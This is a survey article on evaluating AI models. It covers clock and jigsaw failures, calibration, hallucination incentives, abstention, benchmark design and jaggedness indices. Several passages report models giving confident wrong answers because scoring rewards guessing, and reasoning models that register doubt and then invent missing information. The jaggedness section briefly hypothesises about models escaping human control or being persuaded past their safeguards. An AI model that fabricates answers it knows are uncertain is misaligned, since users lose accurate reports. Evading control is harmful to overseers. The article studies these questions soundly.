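The screenwriter John August ran into the same problem with jigsaw puzzles (*Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, 2026). Claude Fable sensibly suggested recording each edge of a piece as a curve and looking for another piece whose curve was its mirror image. But the models put corners in the wrong places and proposed pairs that could not fit. After a lot of help, Claude still had not assembled the border of a 100-piece puzzle. Codex did solve a simple 36-piece digital puzzle on the first attempt.

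August calls his experiments a lark and suspects that models have had little training on such puzzles. He quotes research in which fine-tuning took models from near-random guessing to near-perfect accuracy on jigsaws, and sometimes improved their performance on other visual tasks. If that holds more widely, these failures come more from what developers have trained models to do than from any fixed limit of encoding an image once.

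A confident model may not use tools even when they are available. Given tools, OpenAI's o4-mini used them for only 29.66% of Vo and colleagues' questions, and its accuracy rose by just 1.9 points.

All these agents ran on models released before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so ActiveVision's July scores don't measure the current gap. A different benchmark suggests that the gap is closing quickly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models in October on 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 40.8%. People scored 93.1%.

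These questions test inference more than counting, because Guo and colleagues excluded any that could be answered from a sharper close-up. Even so, they attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception, most often to missing a decisive visual cue or misidentifying a person or object.

### Telling the time

Reading a clock with hands is another task that most people find easy. ClockBench, created by Alek Safar, tests it with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. Models must decide whether each clock shows a possible time, read it if so, and answer questions such as what the time would be in another city, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at reading the time, with 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according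 to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9%. People scored about 90%.

The models' mistakes were also much bigger. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, but for models it was between one and three hours. The geometry of a clock helps to explain this. At *h* hours and *m* minutes, the minute hand is 6*m* degrees past twelve and the hour hand is 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees past it. An error of 30 degrees in the minute hand therefore changes the reading by five minutes, but the same error in the hour hand changes it by an hour.

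The hour hand is also harder for models to read. According to synthsentience in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short of them, as an hour hand's usually does. The model then has to extend the line in its representation of the picture, and it often gets the direction wrong.

Confusing the two hands produces even larger errors. At 3:50, the hour hand is at 115 degrees and the minute hand at 300. Someone who swapped the hands would read about 10:19. A careful reader could catch this, because the supposed hour hand is exactly on the ten, and at 10:19 it should be well past it.

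Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment by Fu and others (not the team behind *Hidden in plain sight*), who fine-tuned models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar clock styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hands, it also became worse at judging their directions. The researchers concluded that the difficulty comes more from combining several visual cues than from a shortage of training data.

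Image generators have a related problem with clocks. Advertisements usually show clocks at about ten past ten, and the generators tend to draw that time whatever the user asks for. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), 48% of the readable clocks drawn by the generator Flux.2 showed 10:10.

That paper introduces a better method of drawing clocks, and its tests also give some newer evidence about reading them. The researchers requested 960 clocks showing quarter hours and had three models read the results. GPT-5.6's reading matched the requested time for 71.8% of the images and Claude Opus 5's for 63.1%. These percentages measure the generator, but they also set a rough minimum for the readers' accuracy, because a misreading would rarely match the requested time by luck. GPT-5.6 must therefore have read at least about 70% of these clocks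 correctly, though quarter hours on ordinary dials are easier to read than the clocks in ClockBench. The third reader, a much smaller network built only to read clocks, matched the requested time most often, for 77.7% of the images.

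## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong, and cope with unfamiliar data?

A model that misreads a clock by an hour does less harm if it reports low confidence, because the user then has a reason to check. In their July 2022 paper on Plex, which called for diverse probing, Tran and colleagues asked whether one model could meet three requirements at once: reporting its uncertainty accurately, coping with unfamiliar data and learning quickly from new examples.

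### The ten tasks of Plex

Tran and colleagues call these three areas uncertainty, robust generalization and adaptation, and they divided them into ten types of task.

| Area | Type of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Of the photos a model labels with 90% confidence, about 90% should have the right label |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | The model passes the retina scans it is least sure of to a doctor |
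| Uncertainty | Open set recognition | A classifier for cats and dogs flags a picture of a rabbit as neither |
| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | If six people in ten see a cat in a blurred photo and four see a dog, the model gives about 60% and 40% |
| Robust generalization | In-distribution generalization | The model trains on some of a clinic's scans and diagnoses others from the same clinic |
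| Robust generalization | Covariate shift | It diagnoses the same disease in scans from different equipment and different patients |
| Robust generalization | Subpopulation shift | It trains on dogs of many kinds but meets only terriers in the test |
| Adaptation | Active learning | It picks the unlabeled photos that people should label next |
| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | It learns to name bird species from five photos of each |
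| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | After those five photos, its confidence is still a good guide to its errors |

The tests used 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing on shifted data. The images ranged from everyday photographs to retina scans and slides of cancerous tissue. The texts included Wikipedia editors' comments, some of them toxic, and requests to chatbots.

Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each dataset's training examples, then used the models' ordinary output probabilities for every task, without designing a special score or adjusting the model for any of them. Earlier methods for spotting unfamiliar images had often made models worse at other things, and ruling out task-specific changes would expose such a trade-off.

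### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of all the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

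Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 of the answers with 95% confidence and gets 72 right, which is 90%. It gives the other 20 with 60% confidence and gets 10 right, which is 50%. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Overall, this model is right 82% of the time. If it withholds the 20 less confident answers, its accuracy on the rest is 90%. But ten of the withheld answers are right, and the model still gives eight confident wrong answers.

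A low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 82 of 100 answers right and gave every answer 82% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to withhold. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the earlier example scores about 0.72. For open set recognition, the AUROC measures how well confidence separates familiar classes from unfamiliar ones.

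### What Plex improved

Tran and colleagues built ViT-Plex on the Vision Transformer, an image classifier, and T5-Plex on the language model T5, and added an ensemble to both. Networks trained separately tend to give different predictions on inputs they handle badly, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence where it should be low. Running many networks takes a lot of computation, so Plex uses BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

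They also replaced the final layer in both models. T5-Plex's new layer raises uncertainty for inputs far from the training examples, and ViT-Plex's estimates how noisy the labels are for each image. The largest ViT-Plex has about 325 million weights and the largest T5-Plex about 880 million. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Plex roughly halved the calibration error on familiar images, which was already below 2.5%. When ViT-Plex chose which images people should label from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, it needed 36% fewer labels to match the best accuracy reached with randomly chosen images. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022), in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, also report that T5-Plex could indicate which part of a request was unfamiliar. For example, it might recognise that a customer was asking about banking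 but not what the customer wanted done.

T5-Plex was still much worse at flagging unsupported requests within a familiar domain (AUROC 0.890) than requests from entirely unfamiliar domains (0.997). Simpler methods did better on some datasets. For example, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages the results, was the best method for deciding which toxic comments to refer to a person.

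On retina scans like those in the fine-tuning data, the largest ViT-Plex was 90.0% accurate, compared with 91.6% for an ensemble trained only on retina scans, so pretraining on web photographs had not helped. But on scans from different equipment and a different group of patients, ViT-Plex was 88.8% accurate and the ensemble 87.6%.

Confidence was less dependable on those unfamiliar scans. Withholding the least certain diagnoses, known as selective prediction, should steadily raise accuracy on the rest, but for every model in the comparison it stopped doing so beyond a certain point. The models tended to be underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. A hospital that had tested selective prediction only on its own scans would have missed this problem.

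Across the vision models, the loss on the pretraining data (the average penalty for wrong predictions) had a correlation of −0.98 with the overall reliability score. This partly weakens the case for testing models in many different ways, since a few tests might be enough. But the loss predicted uncertainty less well than it predicted the other areas, with a correlation of −0.76, and it predicted calibration especially poorly. The averages also hide cases like the retina scans, where pretraining helped on one test but not on a closely related one.

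### Post-training makes confident errors more common

Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. It can include reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some responses over others. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's graphs of the change.

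In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights before and after post-training. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions and measured its confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

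Before post-training, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. Afterwards, each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Mistral-Nemo-12B's calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Many of the confident errors were about fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get few visitors.

In the counts published by Huang and colleagues, 3–4% of answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong before post-training, and 11–26% were wrong after it. Post-trained models also gave many more right answers with high confidence, but a general rise in confidence cannot by itself explain the increase in high-confidence errors.

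Part of the change comes from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training and 1,630 after it, but the post-trained model made only 864 when the researchers removed the format. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 18, 637 and 108. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, yet removing the format eliminated about half of it in Mistral and 85% in Llama. The two causes are hard to separate because post-training also teaches a model how to respond to the format.

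Asking a question again does not reliably catch these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, post-trained models repeated the false answer 68.4% of the time. A method that estimates uncertainty from disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after.

Some kinds of post-training seem to damage calibration more than others. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on correct answers restored good calibration, while reinforcement learning on the same tasks improved accuracy without a similar benefit to calibration. Huang and colleagues limited how far training on preferred answers could widen the gap between an answer and its alternatives, which reduced confident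 errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35.3%.

A chatbot can also state its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which these statements were better calibrated than token probabilities. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finding that chatbots express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

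### Why guessing pays

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. This one resembles Mitchell's example of the nonexistent book.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations first to pretraining. They show that a model that generates only valid statements must be able to tell them from errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, with no pattern to learn, so a model that never saw the date can't tell which is right. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays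 wrong.

The intuition comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. This does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. In the proof, "calibrated" refers to how closely the model's probabilities for whole statements follow those in its training data, not to how sure the model says it is.

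Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

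Their remedy is to subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and state this penalty in the question. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Answering therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% of its answers correct against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong on 76.8% of the questions. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% and declined to answer most of the questions. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

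The researchers also tried to reduce hallucinations by having a model answer each question twice, compare its answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. The table shows average scores for four leading models of the time. For the last two columns, the researchers stated in the prompt that the scoring favored answering only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

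| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy, with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the check, although it improved every model's score when errors were penalized. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also helped by itself. Without that statement, GPT-5 would have scored 0.05 and Grok 4 0.02 under the same penalty. The models could therefore adjust to the penalty, but not by enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

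These results establish that accuracy scores favor guessing. They are weaker evidence that such scores cause models to hallucinate, because the researchers did not train any models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini also doesn't fit the proposed pattern, since OpenAI released it even though it scored lower than an older model on ordinary accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports a more direct test of the causal claim, in which models earned a moderate reward during training for saying "I don't know". The models, particularly the larger ones, gave fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

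### Questions that have no good answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer however much it knows. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, the right response is to ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. They sorted them into six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer;
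- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background leaves out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Some of the questions were mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A model might be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were to begin with. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, which could mean admitting ignorance, asking for details or pointing out a false premise. Its judgments agreed with human ones 88% of the time.

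The 20 models' performance varied widely from one dataset to another. Some were almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Among Meta's Llama models, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion weights made almost no difference on average. This is compatible with the finding that larger models benefit more from rewards for "I don't know", because size may help a model learn to abstain, but only if training rewards it.

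Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they had come from, and they did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of much of their training. Allowing them more reasoning tokens improved their accuracy on ordinary problems but generally made them less likely to abstain. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

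*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution without saying so. Both results resemble the SaliTrap responses that pointed out an impossibility and then answered anyway, and suggest elicitation failure. The models in AbstentionBench, which date from 2024 and early 2025, abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). But GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, which suggests that some later models abstain much more readily, at least when they lack a fact.

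### Confidence about images

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested seven ways of measuring confidence in four vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion weights. For each model, they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three benchmarks. On ordinary images, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83. Confidence therefore helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but a wrong answer still had higher confidence than a right one in roughly a fifth to a quarter of comparisons. They also found that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same.

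Training can make the confidence that a model states in words much more accurate. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees (*v*) and how it reasons (*r*). The overall confidence is 2*vr*/(*v* + *r*), which stays low if either score is low. A model that is 90% sure of its reasoning but 30% sure of what it saw gets an overall confidence of 45%.

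*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two sizes of Qwen3-VL, using ten benchmarks. The average calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.12 in the smaller model and from 0.40 to 0.08 in the larger one. The AUROC rose from about 0.55 to 0.77 in both, so the models had not just learned to lower their confidence on every answer.

But the trained models' confidence depended little on their written reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning before asking the models how confident they were, average confidence rose slightly. When the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, such as a misread number or an arithmetic slip, average confidence fell by only about 0.05 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the smaller trained model's responses contained phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not consistently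 fall after them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could become well calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its work on each question. This would still help a user decide which answers to trust, if the new questions resembled those in training. Calibration varied even across the ten benchmarks. After training, the smaller model's calibration error was 0.017 on everyday questions about photographs, but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

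## How are tests built to cover many kinds of ability?

The average calibration error that Yang and colleagues reported hid large differences between benchmarks, and an average score can hide gaps in ability in the same way. To find these gaps, researchers have to decide which abilities to test, write items that each depend mainly on one of them, and choose people to compare the models with. They also have to report the results so that the weak spots stay visible.

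### Choosing the abilities

The ten types of task in Plex all concerned reliability. For abilities in general, Morris and colleagues describe three ways to draw up a list:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, come from psychology. Ten to twenty broad categories are usually enough, so the results fit in a short document for users. But nobody has yet established that a model's score for an ability like memory predicts how well it does real work.
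- Practical skills, such as writing and coding, mean more to users, and many benchmarks already test them. But one American database has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills, and any short selection from them is hard to justify.
- Deployed impacts are the tasks people actually use AI for. They matter most to policymakers, but they change quickly, and a list of them always lags behind what models can do.

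Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) organize testing by cognitive ability in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

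Lists of abilities based on people may miss some of the strangest model failures. No psychologist would list decoding a two-place letter shift and decoding a three-place shift as separate abilities, yet GPT-4 could usually decode a shift of three and almost never a shift of two. A test that used only one of these shifts would have been very misleading about GPT-4's ability to decode shift ciphers.

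### Isolating one ability at a time

A model can fail a test item for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or pass it without having that ability. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tried to rule out both possibilities with eight small reasoning tasks for BERT and RoBERTa, early families of language models trained to fill in missing words. In one task, the models had to choose "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old.

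The largest RoBERTa model compared people's ages correctly 98% of the time without any training on the task, while a BERT model of similar design scored 50%, no better than guessing. But RoBERTa could compare ages only between about 15 and 105, and birth years only between 1920 and 2000. Evidently it had learned something about typical human ages rather than a general way to compare numbers.

A model may fail such a task only because the sentence is worded awkwardly, so the researchers also fine-tuned the models on a few examples. But a model might then learn the whole task from those examples. As a control, they reduced each sentence to two numbers and a blank, and replaced the possible answers with "blah" and "ya". A model that learned this version just as quickly could not have been relying on prior knowledge of words like "younger". RoBERTa's accuracy fell to chance on this control, which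 suggests that it had been using such knowledge. On four of the eight tasks, every model did poorly compared with the controls.

A year later, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. The tester draws a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or understanding the order of events, and a column for each of three kinds of test:

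- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers, such as whether "The food is not poor" is a complaint.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For instance, adding "You are lame" should not make a message seem more positive.

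The second and third kinds don't need an answer key, because the tester only compares a model's answers before and after the change. Mirzadeh and colleagues' renamed word problems are invariance tests in this sense.

CheckList exposed errors that accuracy scores had hidden. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misclassified 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A RoBERTa model that was 91.3% accurate at spotting duplicate questions always failed to match questions about becoming "more optimistic" with ones about becoming "less pessimistic". In an experiment with people who build language software, those who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. These models are long obsolete, but the method is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's ways of altering text to large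 language models.

Researchers can also measure what existing test items require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales, each rating how much an item demands of one thing, such as understanding other minds, from 0 for none to 5 or more. For example, one puzzle tells a child that Anne moved Sally's marble while Sally was away, then asks where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. The researchers used a language model to apply the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

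Many benchmarks measured something other than what their designers claimed. Some did not cover the full range of difficulty for the ability being tested, and many also required other abilities. Familiarity, answer format and length could also distort scores, although they are unrelated to the ability. Familiar items may have been in the training data, and multiple-choice items allow lucky guesses. An item with ten additions gives a model more chances to make a mistake than an item with one, although the arithmetic is no harder.

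### Where the items come from

Writing test items by hand gives close control but takes a long time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used templates such as "I didn't love the food", in which a program can replace the negation, verb and noun to produce every combination. A template can generate thousands of items, but they all test the same idea.

BIG-bench, released in 2022, got its variety from 450 contributors at 132 institutions. Their 204 tasks included finding checkmate in one move and guessing a film from a row of emoji. Larger models did better overall but still scored well below the human raters. Accuracy rose steadily with size on some tasks, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped, often because the task had several steps or the scoring gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

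Stanford's HELM, from the same year, mostly brought together existing datasets. Its main contribution was to test models on the same scenarios. Previously, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, which made them hard to compare. HELM raised this to 96% for 30 models and, where possible, measured calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy.

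BIG-bench and HELM both needed replacing as models improved. BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 BIG-bench tasks on which models had not yet beaten the average human rater. When models mastered those too, Google DeepMind wrote a harder version of each for BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2025. Stanford has published newer versions of HELM, including one from 2025 with only five scenarios, among them graduate-level science and olympiad mathematics. These updates keep the scores informative about the best models but make the tests narrower. Researchers who drop a task because models have passed it also assume that models will keep passing it, even when it is slightly altered.

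Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test items private to prevent contamination, having an independent party check both the items and the results, and testing each faculty in several formats. They also recommend items that vary in difficulty for people, including easy ones, without which a benchmark cannot reveal puzzling failures.

### Choosing the people to compare with

The human scores in *oLMpics*, which ranged from 85% to 100%, came from two of its authors. They show that the tasks were possible, but people who helped design a test are not typical test-takers.

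Burnell and colleagues propose a much larger sample of adults, representative of the population except that everyone has finished secondary school. The people and the AI systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. For each faculty, the researchers would report the percentage of people a system outperforms. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further study, because no sample captures everything people can do.

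Researchers must also decide what to compare with these people. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is a little like deciding that someone has become more intelligent after picking up a calculator. Morris and colleagues start by comparing the model alone with people without tools, but suggest measuring complete systems as well.

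### A profile and an index of jaggedness

To compare results from tests with different scales, Morris and colleagues convert each one to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average. They also set a limit, *C*, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot dominate the rest:

*z*′ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*))

Here *x* is the model's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. If *C* is 3, a model that is 20 standard deviations above the average person gets a 3. The jaggedness profile is the full set of these numbers, one for each task. The jaggedness index, *J*, is their standard deviation:

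*J* = √[(1 ÷ *N*) Σ (*z*′ − mean of *z*′)²]

where *N* is the number of tasks. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a *J* of zero. The highest possible value is *C*, for a model at the upper limit on half the tasks and the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues illustrated *J* by calculating it for two Google models from two tests. The first was the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, which is scored out of 15. People averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z*-score was (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. The second was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its *z*-score was −1.02.

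With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z*-scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2 = 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had *z*-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a *J* of 0.91. It was better at both tasks, and it was less jagged because its visual reasoning had improved more than its mathematics.

But this result depends on the choice of tasks and people. The AIME scores came from students good enough to qualify for the contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 scores came from a more ordinary group. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3. Adding a task can change the result even more. Suppose the third task is finding closed loops in a tangled rope, and both models score −2 on it. The table gives *J* in each case. Only the first row uses published results.

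| Tasks in the profile | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and visual reasoning | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| The same, with both mathematics scores at 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| The original two, plus a third task at −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 |

In the last row, the newer model is more jagged, although neither model has changed. If the two tasks had been similar mathematics contests, *J* would have been close to zero for both models. Values of *J* can therefore be compared only between models that have taken the same tests, and even then a different set of tests might reverse which model is more jagged.

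### Would measuring jaggedness make AI safer?

Morris and colleagues argue that profiles would help governments and developers see what kind of risk a model poses. One model might be very persuasive but often wrong about facts, while another might be good at breaking into computers and easy to persuade to ignore its safeguards. Repeating the tests on each new model would show which abilities were growing fastest, which would give banks or power companies time to prepare.

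They also suggest that jaggedness can raise or lower risk. A system with one superhuman skill and little common sense might cause accidents, but its weaknesses might also make it depend on people, and so make it less likely to escape their control than a smoother system. If a system's weakest abilities improve, that could be a warning too, because a plan such as a biological attack requires several skills at once. They expect jagged systems to complement human workers and smoother ones to replace them, perhaps suddenly.

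If all this is right, neither a high nor a low *J* is reassuring by itself. The index also falls for very different reasons. A model with *z*-scores of 0.80 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning would have the same *J* as Gemini 3 Pro, 0.91, despite being much worse at both. The limit *C* can also hide dangerous progress, because a model already at the limit in hacking could become ten times better at it without changing its score. There is therefore a much stronger case for publishing profiles than for watching the index, but only if the profiles include the dangerous skills.

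Weaknesses may also offer less protection than the argument assumes, because a system that can use tools or hand part of a job to another model may get around the model's own weaknesses. Claude Fable 5, for example, solved far more of the ActiveVision items when it could write and run code. Morris and colleagues present the links between jaggedness and risk as hypotheses for future research and report no data that would test them.

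### Abilities that current tests miss

A profile cannot show a weakness in an ability that nobody tested. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that this is a common problem, and that the abilities missing from tests tend to be missing from training data too. Text records what people concluded but much less of how they got there, such as the moment when someone noticed a mistake and changed course. The researchers identify six neglected abilities:

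- metacognition;
- cognitive flexibility, which includes dropping a strategy that has stopped working;
- lifelong learning;
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation;
- social and common-sense reasoning;
- emotional intelligence.

Researchers collected the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had reported when they released Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They then had GPT-5.2 sort these into three tiers, from abilities that AI has largely mastered to ones that developers have rarely explored. Almost all the benchmarks were in the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which it must cooperate with a customer. Burnell and colleagues likewise found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social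 cognition.

The survey covers only what companies chose to publish at a launch, which is part of what researchers test. AbstentionBench, for example, tests whether models decline to answer when they should, which is one form of metacognition. The survey's models are also about a year out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, which requires much the same flexibility as ARC-AGI-2. This fits the view that models improve at the abilities that tests measure, since the ARC tests were among the few that measured this flexibility, but one case is weak evidence.

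To show what a missing ability looks like, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models to build a web page with three chess problems, each solvable by checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but none could complete the task reliably. Most often, the chess positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check, which cannot happen in a legal game. A coding agent could have caught such mistakes with a chess library that its program had already loaded. Even after repeated feedback, the agent kept making up positions instead of checking them.

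They look for the same weakness in data on longer tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 80% or 50%. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, the 80% length would be 0.32 times the 50% length (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means the risk per minute falls as a task gets longer, as it would for someone who catches and repairs their own errors. The 50% length grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio hardly changed.

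Mineault and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to metacognition, but differences in task difficulty could also explain it. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, failures will be concentrated in the hard ones, and the ratio will fall even if nobody corrects a mistake. The human figure could also be low because the people differed in skill.

### Using one model to find another's failures

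People can write only so many tests, and they tend to test for weaknesses they already suspect. In an automated search, one model proposes a task, a second model attempts it, and a program or a third model checks the answer. The first model then uses the result to choose its next task.

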